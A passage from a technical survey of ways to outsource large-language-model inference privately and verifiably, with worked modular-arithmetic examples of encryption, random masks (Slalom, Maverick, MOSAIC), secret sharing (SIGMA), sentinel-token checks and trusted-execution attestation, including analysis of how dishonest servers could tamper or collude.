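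A solution with less overhead would be for the client never to react during the run. It would replace any value that it can't decrypt with an encrypted zero, reply at a fixed pace and reject only at the end, if the proof fails. This works only if the proof covers every ciphertext that the two sides exchanged. The verification step that Riasi and colleagues write out takes as input only the proof, the commitments and the final encrypted answer, so the client would need a further check to cover the other ciphertexts.

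### When the server never sees a reaction

Many specialists consider these attacks a minor concern for most uses. *Making CKKS More Secure*, from the open-source encryption library OpenFHE, says of approximate schemes that passive security may fall short for "some special practical applications". Viand and colleagues accept that trusting the server to follow the protocol can be reasonable, such as when institutions that trust each other compute on their own data, or when a company encrypts mainly to comply with regulations. They add that an intruder could take over a trusted server and carry out the same attacks. In their talk, Manulis and Nguyen ask whether passive security is enough in practice and answer "No! (It depends)".

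Whether encryption still protects the input depends mostly on how the client behaves after decrypting. Suppose the hospital uploads a batch of scans every night, collects the encrypted results in the morning and decrypts them on a machine with no connection to the provider. If it never resends a scan, never asks for a refund over a strange result and sends the next batch on schedule whatever the results show, the server has no reaction to observe, and encryption alone keeps the scans private. Changing the key for every batch would limit the damage if the hospital did react, because the server couldn't combine reactions from different nights to find one key. But new keys wouldn't protect the patient with diabetes, since that attack takes only one reaction.

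Viand and colleagues doubt that many services can work this way, because most involve repeated requests. With a chatbot, for example, the client's next message depends on the last reply, and the server can see whether and when that message arrives.

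## Can random masks hide the input while the client checks the result?

Homomorphic encryption hides the input but makes the server do far more computation than running the model normally takes. Random masks avoid this extra computation. The client adds random numbers to its data, the server runs its ordinary multiplication on the masked data, and the client removes the effect of the random numbers from the answer.

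### Putting a mask on and taking it off

Suppose the client wants the layer M = [[2,1],[0,3]] to process its input (5,7), with all arithmetic modulo 101. It picks a random mask, (40,60), and sends the server the input plus the mask, (45,67). The server multiplies this by M and returns (56,100). The client also needs M times the mask, which is (39,79). Subtracting that from the server's answer leaves (17,21), the correct result.

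The server learns nothing about the input from (45,67), however much computing power it has. The input (0,0) with the mask (45,67) would have produced the same message, and every other possible input also has exactly one mask that does so. The client picks all 10,201 masks with equal probability, so every input is equally likely to produce this message. But the client can use each mask only once. If it reused (40,60) to mask the input (9,7), the server could subtract the two messages and learn that the first number had gone up by 4 and the second hadn't changed.

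The client can run Freivalds's check on the masked values before removing the mask. With the random pair (1,10), the answer (56,100) gives 1,056, which is 46 modulo 101. The combined weights (2,31) and the masked input (45,67) give 2,167, which is also 46 modulo 101, so the answer passes the check.

As with encrypted results, checking the result before using it also protects privacy. Without the check, the server could return (56,99), and the client would read its second value as 20 instead of 21. The activation function (subtract 20, replace negatives with zero) would then give 0 instead of 1. If the hidden value were 15, the function would give 0 with or without this error. A client that complained about a strange final answer would therefore reveal something about the hidden value. With the check, the client rejects (56,99) whatever the input is.

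### Which steps a mask can't cover

Masks work for matrix multiplication because M times a sum equals the sum of the separate products. An activation function doesn't have this property. If the server applied it to the masked product (56,100), the result would be (36,80). Applying it to the mask's product (39,79) gives (19,59), and subtracting that leaves (17,21), but the right answer is (0,1). So the client has to remove the mask, apply the activation function itself, and add a new mask to the result before the next layer.

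Attention, the step in a language model that relates each word to the earlier ones, is a further obstacle because it multiplies two tables that both depend on the prompt. Suppose the client hides 5 and 7 by adding the masks 40 and 60. The server computes 45·67, and the client must subtract 5·60 + 40·7 + 40·60 to get 5·7. The first two terms contain the input, so the client can't prepare them in advance. *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (2025) lists this problem first among the reasons earlier systems could hand over too little of the work.

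Even for matrix multiplication, masking saves the client no work if the client computes the mask's product directly, because M·(40,60) takes as many multiplications as M·(5,7). The client gains only if it did this work earlier, while its machine was idle, or if it can get the product with less computation.

### Slalom: preparing the masks in advance

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses a trusted execution environment to mask inputs on the client's behalf. This is a protected area of a chip in the provider's server that shields code and data from the server's operator. Before any request arrives, the protected area generates masks from a short secret seed, multiplies each by the weights of its layer, and stores the products in encrypted form. During inference, an ordinary GPU in the same server multiplies the masked inputs by the weights.

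The division of labor suits image classifiers such as VGG16, where the protected area has to do only about 1.5% of the computation itself. Slalom processed 10.7 times as many VGG16 requests per second as the protected area could alone, and 4.1 times as many for a version of MobileNet, a network designed to need little computation. Rounding the models' values to whole numbers reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. Each VGG16 image requires more than 50 MB of traffic between the two chips, so the masking party has to be close to the GPU.

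Tramèr and Boneh also made Freivalds's check fast enough for a single input. The protected area picks one secret random pair, computes its product with the weights once, and uses the pair and the product for every request. In the example, it would keep the pair (1,10) and the product (2,31).

Such a check can weaken with reuse, because the server learns a little about the secret pair from each rejected answer. The pair (1,10) misses only errors that are multiples of (−10,1). Errors in the example can point in 102 different directions, so a server that tried them one by one would find the direction that always passes after at most 101 rejections. Slalom's actual settings give the server less than one chance in 22 billion of passing off a wrong answer from a 50-layer network. That bound weakens in proportion to the number of uses, so after a million requests it would be about one in 22,000.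 A protected area that picks a new pair after the first rejection avoids most of this weakening, but must then go through all the weights again.

Slalom's speed figures exclude the time spent preparing the masks. In 2024, Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues pointed out in *Slalom at the Carnival* that this preparation means running every matrix multiplication in the network on the masks inside the protected area. Preparing the masks and answering the request therefore take longer in total than running the whole model there. If requests come in steadily, the masks run out. The published prototype also computed the masks' products outside the protected area, which its developers noted in a code comment was insecure. Slalom is still useful for a service that is busy by day and can prepare masks at night, which is roughly the case Tramèr and Boneh had in mind.

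*SpliTEE* (2026) divides the work in the same way for language models but replaces the one-time masks with noise based on differential privacy, which limits but does not eliminate what an observer can learn. In its tests, Slalom's masks took 2 seconds longer than the noise for 400 tokens and almost 5 seconds longer for 800. Saving about six milliseconds per token seems a poor reason to accept the weaker guarantee for medical data.

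### Masks from a public list

Bruhns and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed to prepare masks. The GPU publishes a list of random vectors and the product of each with the weights. The protected area secretly picks some of the vectors and adds them to make a mask. Adding the matching products gives the mask's product with the weights, without any multiplication. The team reported speedups of 2.2 to 11 times and gave a security proof based on how hard it is to work out which vectors went into a sum.

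The server can learn about the input without knowing how many times the client added each mask vector. Suppose the list contains only (40,60), and the client adds it once to the input (5,7) and sends (45,67). The server calculates 3·45 − 2·67 = 1. Because 3·40 − 2·60 = 0, the mask has no effect on this combination, so the server learns that three times the input's first number minus twice its second is exactly 1. It would learn the same fact if the client had added the vector twice or not at all.

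Merbaum and colleagues show that this attack always works when the list has fewer vectors than the input has numbers. With 256 vectors and an input of 4,096 numbers, the server could get 3,840 equations about the 4,096 unknowns while following the protocol. A longer list would stop the attack, but the scheme is efficient only with a shorter one.

### Maverick: checking an encoded answer

Merbaum and colleagues built Maverick, published in September 2026, so that both the check and the masks would take little computation for every new input. It applies only to open-weight models.

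A client can save work by checking only a few entries of an answer. This catches a server that gets every entry wrong, but it will probably miss a single wrong entry. If one of a layer's 16,384 outputs is wrong, a client that checks 31 of them at random will miss it 99.8% of the time.

Maverick fixes this with an error-correcting code, which turns a list of numbers into a longer list so that changing any entry of the original changes many entries of the longer one. A small code might turn (a, b) into (a, b, a+b, a+2b). Unless a and b are both zero, at most one of the four can be zero. The code's relative distance, δ, is the fraction of entries that must be nonzero, which is 3/4 here.

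Let G be the table that describes the code. Anyone can compute Q = GᵀM in advance by applying the code to the columns of M. In the example, Q has the rows (2,1), (0,3), (2,4) and (2,7).

1. The server returns (56,100) for the masked input (45,67).
2. The client encodes the answer and gets (56,100,55,54).
3. It picks a row at random, say the fourth, and multiplies it by the masked input. 2·45 + 7·67 = 559, which leaves 54.
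4. This matches the fourth entry of the encoded answer, so the client accepts.

If a server returned (56,99), its answer would be encoded as (56,99,54,52). The server changed only one number, but three of the four encoded entries would be wrong, so the client would catch the server three times out of four.

In practice the client picks t rows, multiplies each by a random nonzero number and adds them up, so that it makes a single comparison. If F is the set of numbers in use and |F| its size, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most

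(1 − δ)^t + 1/(|F| − 1).

The first term covers the case where all t rows miss the wrong entries, and the second covers the case where the client picks some wrong entries but the random multipliers make them cancel out. Merbaum and colleagues use a code with δ = 1/2, t = 31 and about two billion possible numbers, so each term is about one in two billion. One check therefore has about a one in a billion chance of missing a wrong answer. They run the check twice, which lowers the chance to about one in a billion billion.

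This guarantee holds against a server with unlimited computing power, because its proof uses only counting. Q contains no client secrets, so the provider can publish one copy for all its clients, and a suspicious client can recompute it from the weights. But Q also reveals the weights. In the example, its first two rows are M, and a client can recover M from Q for any such code.

### Masks that are cheap to remove

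Maverick's masks come from a second public code. The example here reuses the small code from before, whose four columns are (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,2). The provider multiplies M by each column and publishes the results as a table P with columns (2,0), (1,3), (3,3) and (4,6).

The client now picks a sparse secret, a list that is zero almost everywhere, such as (0,0,20,20). The mask is then 20·(1,1) + 20·(1,2) = (40,60). To get the product of M and the mask without multiplying by M, the client combines the same columns of P, 20·(3,3) + 20·(4,6) = (140,180), which is (39,79) modulo 101.

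This saves no work with four columns. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, though, the code has 131,072 columns and the client picks 154 of them, so computing the mask's product takes about 2.5 million multiplications instead of 268 million. The server can't cancel all the code's columns at once, as it could with the shorter list, because they far outnumber the entries of the input.

The masks are no longer perfectly random, because a short secret determines each one. Their security depends on the dual-LPN assumption. Let G be a public table with n rows and N columns, where N is larger than n. Let e be a list of N numbers, with random nonzero values at t random positions and zeros everywhere else. Under this assumption, nobody with realistic computing power can tell G·e from n uniformly random numbers, even if they know G.

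LPN, or "learning parity with noise", is an older problem about solving linear equations when a few of them contain errors. The LPN assumption is that H·s + e, where H is a public matrix, s is a random secret and e holds the errors, can't be told apart from random numbers. If G is chosen so that G·H = 0, multiplying by G removes s and leaves G·e, so assuming that G·e looks random is equivalent to assuming LPN.

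The assumption fails for some codes. Reed–Solomon codes, for example, have a fast method of finding the errors, which would expose the secret. Merbaum and colleagues use a code that repeats each number eight times, shuffles the results, multiplies each by a random constant and takes running totals, then shuffles, multiplies and takes running totals again. All known practical attacks on such codes look for a weighted sum of the mask's entries that comes out slightly less random than it should. A large relative distance makes this imbalance tiny, because every such sum then involves at least half of the N positions, and the sparse secret is almost certain to touch some of them. For the usual security level of 128 bits, the rule is

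t ≥ ln 2 · (128 − log₂ N)/δ,

which for N = 131,072 and δ = 1/2 gives 0.693·111/0.5, or 154 columns.

This is good evidence but not a proof. Someone who found a better attack could unmask every prompt they had recorded. They still couldn't get the client to accept a wrong answer, because the check doesn't depend on the assumption.

### How much work the client saves

On one processor core, with a matrix of 16,384 rows and columns, the client's work took 7.27 milliseconds, including making the mask, removing it and checking the answer. Multiplying by the matrix directly took 135.12 milliseconds, 18.6 times as long. The speedup fell to 2.5 times at 2,048 rows, and at 1,024 rows direct multiplication would have been faster for the client. Preparing P and Q for the largest matrix took 273 seconds, about 2,000 times as long as one multiplication, but one party can do it once for everybody.

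Masks need whole numbers, as proofs do. After each matrix product, Maverick's client converts back to decimals, applies the activation function and rounds again before the next product. Totals therefore don't grow from layer to layer, and 31-bit numbers are enough. Merbaum and colleagues measured the effect of this rounding on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity rose negligibly, from 7.9435 to 7.9464 for Qwen3-32B and from 3.6744 to 3.6748 for Qwen2.5-72B, and fell by 0.2% for Llama 4.

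The most striking speed figures are for the verification-only mode, in which the client sends a readable prompt and the server streams back the output of every matrix product. The client checks these products and uses them to repeat the remaining steps. For Qwen3-32B, a laptop and a desktop with a small graphics card produced tokens 81 to 270 times as fast as they could by running the model themselves. This comparison favors Maverick, because Qwen3-32B didn't fit in either machine's memory and had to be read from disk for every token. A computer with somewhat more memory would narrow the gap considerably. The same two machines also used Llama 4, which has 400 billion weights and which neither could have run on its own, at 7 to 33 tokens per second.

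In this mode the client stores 1.65 GB for Qwen3-32B, most of it the token embedding table. It keeps storage this small by combining its random rows of Q once and reusing the result for every request, so its check can weaken with reuse, as Slalom's does. The client can get a new check in about 1.5 seconds, compared with more than 7 for the method that reads all the weights, but only if it has the 256 GB Q on its disk.

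Hiding the input also requires P. With the code from the single-matrix tests, P has eight four-byte numbers per weight, or more than two terabytes for a model with 72 billion weights. Merbaum and colleagues call storage a key bottleneck of their approach. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that needs only 179 MB on the client's side for a 70-billion-weight model but relies on two servers that don't collude.

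### A round trip for every matrix

The client must unmask each product before it can compute the input to the next one, so the two sides exchange messages throughout the run. Maverick merges matrices that act on the same input, which reduces round trips for one token of Qwen3-32B from 449 to 257.

Over an ordinary internet connection with a delay of 10 milliseconds, 257 round trips take about 2.6 seconds per token, so a reply of 200 tokens would take more than eight minutes before any computation. In the verifying mode, the server sends about 13.8 MB per token after compression. Masked numbers look random and don't compress, so in the private mode it sends about 19 MB per token, and about as much for every token of the prompt. A hospital therefore can't use the private mode from its own building with a remote provider. Merbaum and colleagues tested it only between GPUs in a single machine,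 with a GPU that the real client trusts acting as the client.

In those tests the client checked the whole reply at the end. It multiplied the input and output of each matrix product by a secret random number, added them up across the reply, and ran one check on the totals. This is efficient but reopens a small leak. The server can't read the scores the model gives each possible next token, but it knows which position belongs to the end-of-reply token and can add a large number there. Whether the client then stops asking for tokens depends on the hidden scores, and the server sees when it stops. The formal privacy guarantee covers the masked numbers but not the length of the reply.

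A client would close this channel by checking each token before asking for the next. In the verifying mode, waiting until the end to check made generation at most 8% faster, so checking every token is probably worth the slowdown.

### MOSAIC hides the weights too

MOSAIC, a 2026 system by James Hsin-yu Chiang and three co-authors, also uses one trusted GPU and several untrusted ones. It masks the weights as well as the input, so the untrusted GPUs learn neither.

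This example, with arithmetic modulo 101, shows how weights can be masked. The trusted side adds R = [[3,6],[5,10]] to the weights M and gives the server the sum, [[5,7],[5,13]]. For the masked input (45,67), the server returns (88,86). The trusted side then subtracts two products. The first, (14,71), is the product of the masked weights and the input's mask, which the trusted side can compute in advance. The second is R times the real input, (5,7), which is quick to compute because both rows of R are multiples of (1,2). Multiplying (1,2) by the input gives 5 + 14 = 19, and 19 times (3,5) is (57,95). Subtracting both products leaves M·(5,7) = (17,21).

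This R is a bad mask because five times the first disguised row minus three times the second cancels it, as the server's trick did with the public list, and reveals the same combination of M's rows. Merbaum and colleagues describe an extension of Maverick that instead uses "trapdoored" matrices as masks. These look random to anyone without a secret key, but whoever has the key can multiply by them quickly. *VeriSplit* (2024), a design for household devices, also masks the weights, but splits the work among several helpers so that the masks cancel out.

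Merbaum and colleagues ran MOSAIC's code against their own on Qwen2.5-72B:

| | Maverick | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, trusted and untrusted | 1 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Trusted GPU's time per token | 19 to 27 ms, with masks prepared beforehand | 43 ms, including the masks |
| Untrusted side's time per token | 22 ms | 479 ms |
| Tokens per second | 18 to 22 | 1.8 |
| Hides the weights from the untrusted GPUs | No | Yes |
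| Checks the untrusted GPUs' answers | Yes | No |
| Adds noise to the results | No | Yes |

The trusted GPU's time matters most because that GPU is the scarce resource. The comparison is uneven, though, because Maverick's figure excludes the work of making its masks. In the single-matrix tests, making and removing masks took nearly half of the client's time, so including mask preparation would narrow the gap. The difference on the untrusted side is too large for mask preparation to explain. It comes mostly from hiding the weights, which take about 290 GB and three GPUs when masked, and an open-weight model doesn't need that protection.

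Because MOSAIC does not check results, it is also exposed to attacks that exploit the trusted side's reactions. Merbaum and colleagues prove that a sound check can be added to any scheme of this kind without weakening its privacy. For MOSAIC, the check would have to work on the disguised weights and allow for the noise in MOSAIC's results.

Neither system covers a client that makes its own masks while the provider keeps the weights secret. The client can't compute the product of the mask and the weights because it doesn't have the weights, and it can't ask the provider for the product without revealing the mask. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) identifies this as the core difficulty of its own design, in which a protected virtual machine does the masking.

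### When a trusted GPU makes masks unnecessary

Slalom's masks made sense in 2018 because the protected area was part of an ordinary processor, at least 50 times slower than a GPU. Newer GPUs have their own protected mode, which slows most language-model requests by less than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). A provider with enough such GPUs can run the whole model inside them without masks, round trips or terabytes of tables.

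Masks are still worth considering in a data center that has a few protected GPUs and many ordinary ones. They might also suit a client that doesn't trust the chip's protection, but that client would have to install its own machine next to the provider's.

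## What changes if the work is split among servers that do not collude?

With random masks, the client needs the product of each mask and the model's weights, and calculating that product takes the most computation. A second server can do this for the client. Neither server learns the client's data as long as the two never combine what they hold.

### Shares of a hidden number

Suppose a hospital wants to apply the layer M = [[2,1],[0,3]] to its input (5,7), with all arithmetic modulo 101. It sends random numbers, (40,60), to server A and the input minus those numbers, (66,48), to server B. Each server multiplies what it received by M. Server A returns (39,79), server B returns (79,43), and the hospital adds the two to get the correct result, (17,21).

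This is additive secret sharing, and each server holds one share. Server A has only random numbers and server B has the input under a random mask, so neither learns anything on its own. With three servers, the hospital can split its data so that any two together still learn nothing.

The attention step multiplies two hidden numbers, which the servers can't do if each works only with its own shares. They use a multiplication triple, which is two random numbers u and v and their product w, all split into shares between the servers in advance. Suppose the hidden numbers are 5 and 7, u is 10 and v is 20, so w is 200, or 99 modulo 101.

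1. The servers add their shares of u to their shares of the 5 and exchange the results, so both learn 5 + 10 = 15. They learn 7 + 20 = 27 in the same way.
2. Each server multiplies 15 by its share of the 7, subtracts 27 times its share of u, and adds its share of w.
3. The results are shares of 15·7 − 27·10 + 200 = 35, which is 5·7.

The servers have seen only 15 and 27, the masked versions of the hidden numbers. They can use each triple only once, as with any mask.

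### SIGMA and its dealer

Activation functions are harder. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) handles them with function secret sharing, which is easiest to understand as a pair of tables. Suppose the hidden value is 21 and a third party, the dealer, has picked a mask of 30. Both servers know the sum, 51, but neither knows the mask. The dealer prepares a table with 101 entries, in which entry n is the activation function of n − 30 plus a new mask, 44. With the usual rule (subtract 20, replace negatives with zero), entry 51 is 1 + 44 = 45. The dealer splits every entry into two shares and gives each server one table of shares. Both servers look up entry 51 and add their shares to get 45, the masked input to the next step.

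In practice, values can have 50 bits, so a full table would have 2^50 entries. Function secret sharing replaces the two tables with two short keys. For a table that is zero except at one secret entry, the formula in the SIGMA paper gives a key of about 725 bytes.

Every activation in every request needs new keys. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that SIGMA needs about 15 GB of keys and about 0.9 GB of communication between the servers to process a 128-token text with GPT-2. The paper's newer system needs about 12 GB of keys and takes 1.07 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds for SIGMA.

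SIGMA ran 12 to 19 times as fast as the best earlier systems. It still took 38 seconds to generate one token with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and a reply needs hundreds of tokens.

The two parties in SIGMA are the client and the provider, so the client does about half the work and needs its own GPU. A hospital without a GPU would hire two outside servers and split its data between them.

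### What non-collusion asks for

In the table example, a server that knows 51 can find the hidden 21 if it learns the dealer's mask, 30. The hospital must therefore trust that the two servers don't collude with each other and that neither colludes with the dealer. The hospital could act as the dealer itself, but then it would have to make and send gigabytes of keys for every token.

The mathematics does not prevent the servers from colluding. They could pool their shares in a single file transfer that the hospital would never see, and they could do it years later if both had kept their records. A court with authority over both companies could order them to do so. An intruder would have to break into both servers, which is harder than breaking into one unless both run the same software with the same flaw.

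The servers also have to be close together. The 0.9 GB that SIGMA's parties exchange for GPT-2 would take about 23 seconds to send at 305 megabits per second, compared with less than one second on a fast local network. Putting both servers in the same data center would fix the delay, but it would give the data center's operator physical access to both. The same problem arises when two companies rent machines from the same cloud provider.

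For a hospital that would otherwise use one ordinary cloud service, splitting the work between two unrelated companies whose contracts forbid pooling data is a real improvement. But it protects the data much less than encryption does against anyone who can put pressure on both companies.

Some designs save communication by letting one party see the model's intermediate values in shuffled order, but they lack the guarantee of secret sharing. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from intermediate values, even shuffled ones. According to *Cascade*, a post by Ritual, where some of these researchers work, the attack broke the published protocols PermLLM, STIP and Centaur.

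### Servers that are assumed to follow the rules

Secret sharing hides the input but does not let the client check the answer. If server B returns (79,44) instead of (79,43), the hospital gets (17,22) and cannot tell that it is wrong. If the hospital later complains about a strange result, the complaint can leak information about the input, as it can when results are encrypted.

Most private-inference protocols assume that every party follows the protocol. *SecureRouter* (2026) calls this semi-honest model the standard one for established systems. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) defines private two-party inference in the same terms, and SIGMA's security proof also covers only semi-honest parties. Some systems aim to stay secure even when a party deviates from the protocol. They include Shark, a 2025 system whose title calls it "actively secure", and the one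 in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which uses protected chips.

One cheating server can spoil an answer, but it can't secretly save money by switching to a smaller model on its own. If server B used different weights from server A, their shares would combine into nonsense. Both servers would have to switch, and two companies that can agree to do that can probably also agree to pool their shares and recover the client's input.

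A client that doesn't mind both servers reading its input can use two servers just to check the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) describes a protocol in which a client queries two competing servers and, if they disagree, finds out which is right in a logarithmic number of rounds. The usual way to do this is to compare the servers' values halfway through the computation, then halfway through the part where they diverge, and so on. For 80 layers this takes about seven rounds, after which the client has to check only one layer.

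### Check values that the model's owner publishes

Gupta, Katz and Miers drop the semi-honest assumption. Their two servers may deviate from the protocol in any way as long as they don't collude. Neither server learns anything about the client's queries, and the client verifies the result with information that the model's owner posts along with the weights. The method therefore applies to open-weight models.

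It is also 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, and the servers do no more work than ordinary inference requires. If the speedup held for SIGMA's 38-second run, a token would take about three seconds. For Llama 2-70B, the client stores 179 MB instead of the 140 GB it would need to run the model itself.

Merbaum and colleagues, whose own system uses one server, object that whoever prepares the check values must not collude with the server that does the computing, and that the check is sound only against a server with limited computing power. A small check with both limitations shows where they come from, though it may differ in detail from the one that Gupta, Katz and Miers use.

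The check works modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so the layer's arithmetic is now modulo 11. The correct output for (5,7) is (6,10).

1. The model's owner picks a secret random pair, r = (1,10). It publishes 2 to the power of each number, (2,12). The combined weights r·M are (2,9), and it publishes 2 to the power of those as well, (4,6).
2. The server returns (6,10).
3. The client computes 2^6 · 12^10 from the answer and 4^5 · 6^7 from its input. Both leave 13, so it accepts.

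If the owner told the server that r is (1,10), the server could return (7,0) instead. This also leaves 13, so the client would accept a wrong answer. A server that could work out r from the published numbers could do the same. Working out r this way is easy modulo 23 but infeasible at the sizes used in practice, unless somebody finds a much better method.

The server can run this public check too, so it learns nothing new from a rejection, and the check doesn't weaken with use as Slalom's does.

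The condition on the owner is a more serious objection than the assumption of limited computing power, which most practical proof systems also need. Clients already rely on the owner of an open-weight model to release good weights, and here they must also rely on the owner to delete r. This is a problem when the owner also sells access to the model, because the party that prepared the check may then be one of the servers. If several organizations each contributed a random part of r, the client would need only one of them to be honest.

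Maverick avoids both conditions, but Merbaum and colleagues acknowledge that Gupta, Katz and Miers need far less storage on the client's side.

### Proofs that several servers make together

Servers that hold shares can also make an ordinary proof together. In the sum-check example, the prover had to send the curve q(t) = 10 − t − 2t², whose coefficients are 2x₁, 2x₂ − 3x₁ and x₁ − x₂ for the inputs x₁ and x₂. Server A computes these from its share, (40,60), and gets 80, 0 and 81. Server B gets 31, 100 and 18 from (66,48). Modulo 101, their sums are 10, 100 and 99, which equal 10, −1 and −2, so the servers have produced the right message without reading the input or talking to each other.

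*Confidential and Verifiable Machine Learning Delegations on the Cloud* (Wu, Homsi and Zhang, 2024) presents such a system. The client also splits the model's weights among the servers, so some steps multiply two hidden numbers and need triples, but the servers still do most of the proof locally.

The data stays private if at least one server is honest. The client can check the result even if all the servers collude, because it verifies a normal proof, and that check doesn't depend on who made the proof. Colluding servers could therefore learn the hospital's data but could not make the hospital accept a wrong diagnosis.

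Wu and colleagues ran their tests on three servers over a simulated fast local network. A three-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits took 2.6 seconds, including the proof, and LeNet took 288 seconds. vPIN's proof for LeNet on encrypted images took about 37 times as long, although on different hardware.

They also say that the proof takes only 2% of the total time for matrix multiplication, but their measurements leave this in doubt. For 256 × 256 matrices, they list 0.591 seconds for the multiplication, 0.15 for the proof and 0.601 for the total, which is less than the sum of the parts. The 2% holds only if the 0.15 is wrong. The 0.15 is probably right, because it fits the pattern that the proof time roughly doubles each time the matrix size does. If so, the proof took a fifth to a quarter of the total time. For smaller matrices it took more than a quarter. That is still a small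 overhead, since a lone prover usually spends many times longer on the proof than on the computation.

These results are out of date on speed. Merbaum and colleagues cite FlashProve as taking 58.8 seconds to prove one token from a model with 400 billion weights, using a single prover with plaintext data. Joint proofs could borrow some of its techniques, but the servers would first have to run the model on secret shares, which takes most of the time in the matrix tests.

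The loan applicant from an earlier section could also use joint proofs, splitting the bank records among three machines rented from different companies and forwarding the resulting proof to the lender.

### Hiding test tokens in the prompt

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses the privacy of the prompt to verify inference with little extra overhead, because a server that can't read the prompt can't tell which parts of it are tests.

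1. The client picks a sequence of three tokens at random from a public list. A trusted party has already run the model on every sequence in the list and recorded its logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token.
2. The client inserts these sentinel tokens at random positions in its prompt. It sets the attention step so that the sentinels and the real words ignore each other, which leaves the answer unchanged.
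3. The servers process the whole text under a privacy method such as SIGMA.
4. The client compares the logits at the three positions with the recorded ones.

The servers do about 3% more work for a 100-token prompt. The check works only if a dishonest run differs from the recorded logits by more than an honest run does. Pal and colleagues measured these differences on small Llama and Qwen models, using 50,000 sequences for each. The distance in the table is the sum of the differences over all the logits.

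| What changed | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the batch size (honest), largest distance | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| One step of further training, smallest distance | 471 | 1,090 |
| Weights simplified very slightly, smallest distance | 833 | 7,223 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits, smallest distance | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| A different model from the same family, smallest distance | 329,096 | 643,719 |

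Pal and colleagues suggest rejecting anything above a threshold between 15 and 20. The gap between 10.91 and 471 is wide, but both figures come from ordinary GPU runs. SIGMA rounds everything to whole numbers and approximates some functions, so an honest run inside it may well exceed 20. The threshold would have to be set using tests inside the private system.

A server could guess where the three sentinels are, process only those tokens properly and return anything for the rest. With a 14-token prompt, there are 680 ways to place the sentinels among the 17 positions, so a guess succeeds with probability 1/680, or about 0.0015. With a 100-token prompt, the chance is one in 176,851, or about six in a million. Pal and colleagues give lower figures, but the differences hardly matter in practice. They put the first probability below 0.001, which is true only for prompts of at least 17 tokens,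 and the second at roughly one in a million.

Skipping a single token is much harder to detect. With three sentinels added to a 100-token prompt, a server that skips one of the 103 positions at random fails the check only if that position holds a sentinel, so it passes about 97% of the time. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such a server saves hardly any computation.

That is a fair answer for a lazy server but not for a malicious one. The client chooses the next word from the scores at the last real token, and 97% of the time that token is in the last position. A single server that tampers with its share there can change the next word with only a 3% risk of detection. If it altered every word of a 100-token reply, it would go undetected about 13% of the time, because the client picks new positions for each token.

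Pal and colleagues advise against using sentinels alone with multi-party computation. In their second protocol, the client also mixes one of 100 secret noise patterns into every real token. A small trained module recovers the pattern from the model's final output at each position. A server that skips a token then has at most a 1% chance of guessing its pattern.

The module is right about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, a client that required a match at all 100 positions would reject an honest answer 63% of the time. If the client instead tolerated a few mismatches, it would again let the server skip a few tokens.

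Tampering also remains possible. In the model tested, the module turns 2,048 numbers into 100 scores, one for each pattern, by a single matrix multiplication. At least 1,948 independent changes to those numbers would leave every score the same. A server that knew the module's weights could add such a change to its share, alter the next word and pass the noise check every time.

If both servers cheat but don't pool their shares, they can still find the sentinels without guessing, because they can run any calculation on shared data, including one that uses the hidden attention settings to pick the sentinels out. They could then run the full model on three tokens and one that needs less compute on the rest. The attack on VERITAS did the same under encryption, so a single server that computes on encrypted prompts could try it too. The security analysis by Pal and colleagues covers guessing and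 substitute models but not this attack.

The sentinels are good at catching a provider that has loaded the wrong model by mistake or that takes the most obvious shortcut, but they do not replace a proof if a server might deliberately change answers.

Their main attraction is speed. With SIGMA, the second protocol took 22.1 seconds per token for Llama 2-7B, compared with 369.7 seconds for the proof system zkLLM on the same hardware. Pal and colleagues also report 22.2 seconds over a slow connection between distant machines. That figure can't include all of SIGMA's traffic, because at the stated 305 megabits per second, SIGMA would need 23 seconds just to send the data for GPT-2, which has about a fiftieth as many weights.

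Newer provers are faster than zkLLM, but they have access to the prompt. The sentinel scheme still took 38 minutes to produce a 100-token reply on a fast local network.

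## Can trusted hardware give both privacy and a checkable result?

Encryption, masks and split servers keep readable data off the provider's machines, but they slow a large model down or need extra equipment and parties. A trusted execution environment lets the provider's machine work on readable data and is designed to stop the machine's owner from seeing it. Slalom used one to make its masks, in a small, slow protected area of an ordinary processor. Current server processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). They encrypt whatever it writes to memory, with keys that the owner's software never holds. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs can join the protected area, but only alongside a processor with such a feature, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains.

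### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants an open-weight model on a rented server to summarize a patient's record.

1. The protected machine starts, and the processor hashes the software it loads. The result is the software's measurement.
2. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The hospital sends a random number. The processor replies with a report that contains the measurement, the public key, the hospital's number and the version of its own firmware. It signs the report with a key that only a genuine chip should have.
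4. The hospital checks the signature, makes sure the random number is the one it sent (an old report would have a different one), and compares the measurement with the one the provider has published. It also checks a report from the GPU.
5. The hospital encrypts the record to the public key. The software inside decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the summary for the hospital.

The server's owner sees only ciphertext going in and out. If the provider had changed the software to copy every record to a file, the measurement would have changed too, and the hospital would not have sent anything.

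This procedure is called remote attestation. It relies on a chain of certificates in which the chip maker vouches for the signing key (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

### Loading the right model and computing the right answer

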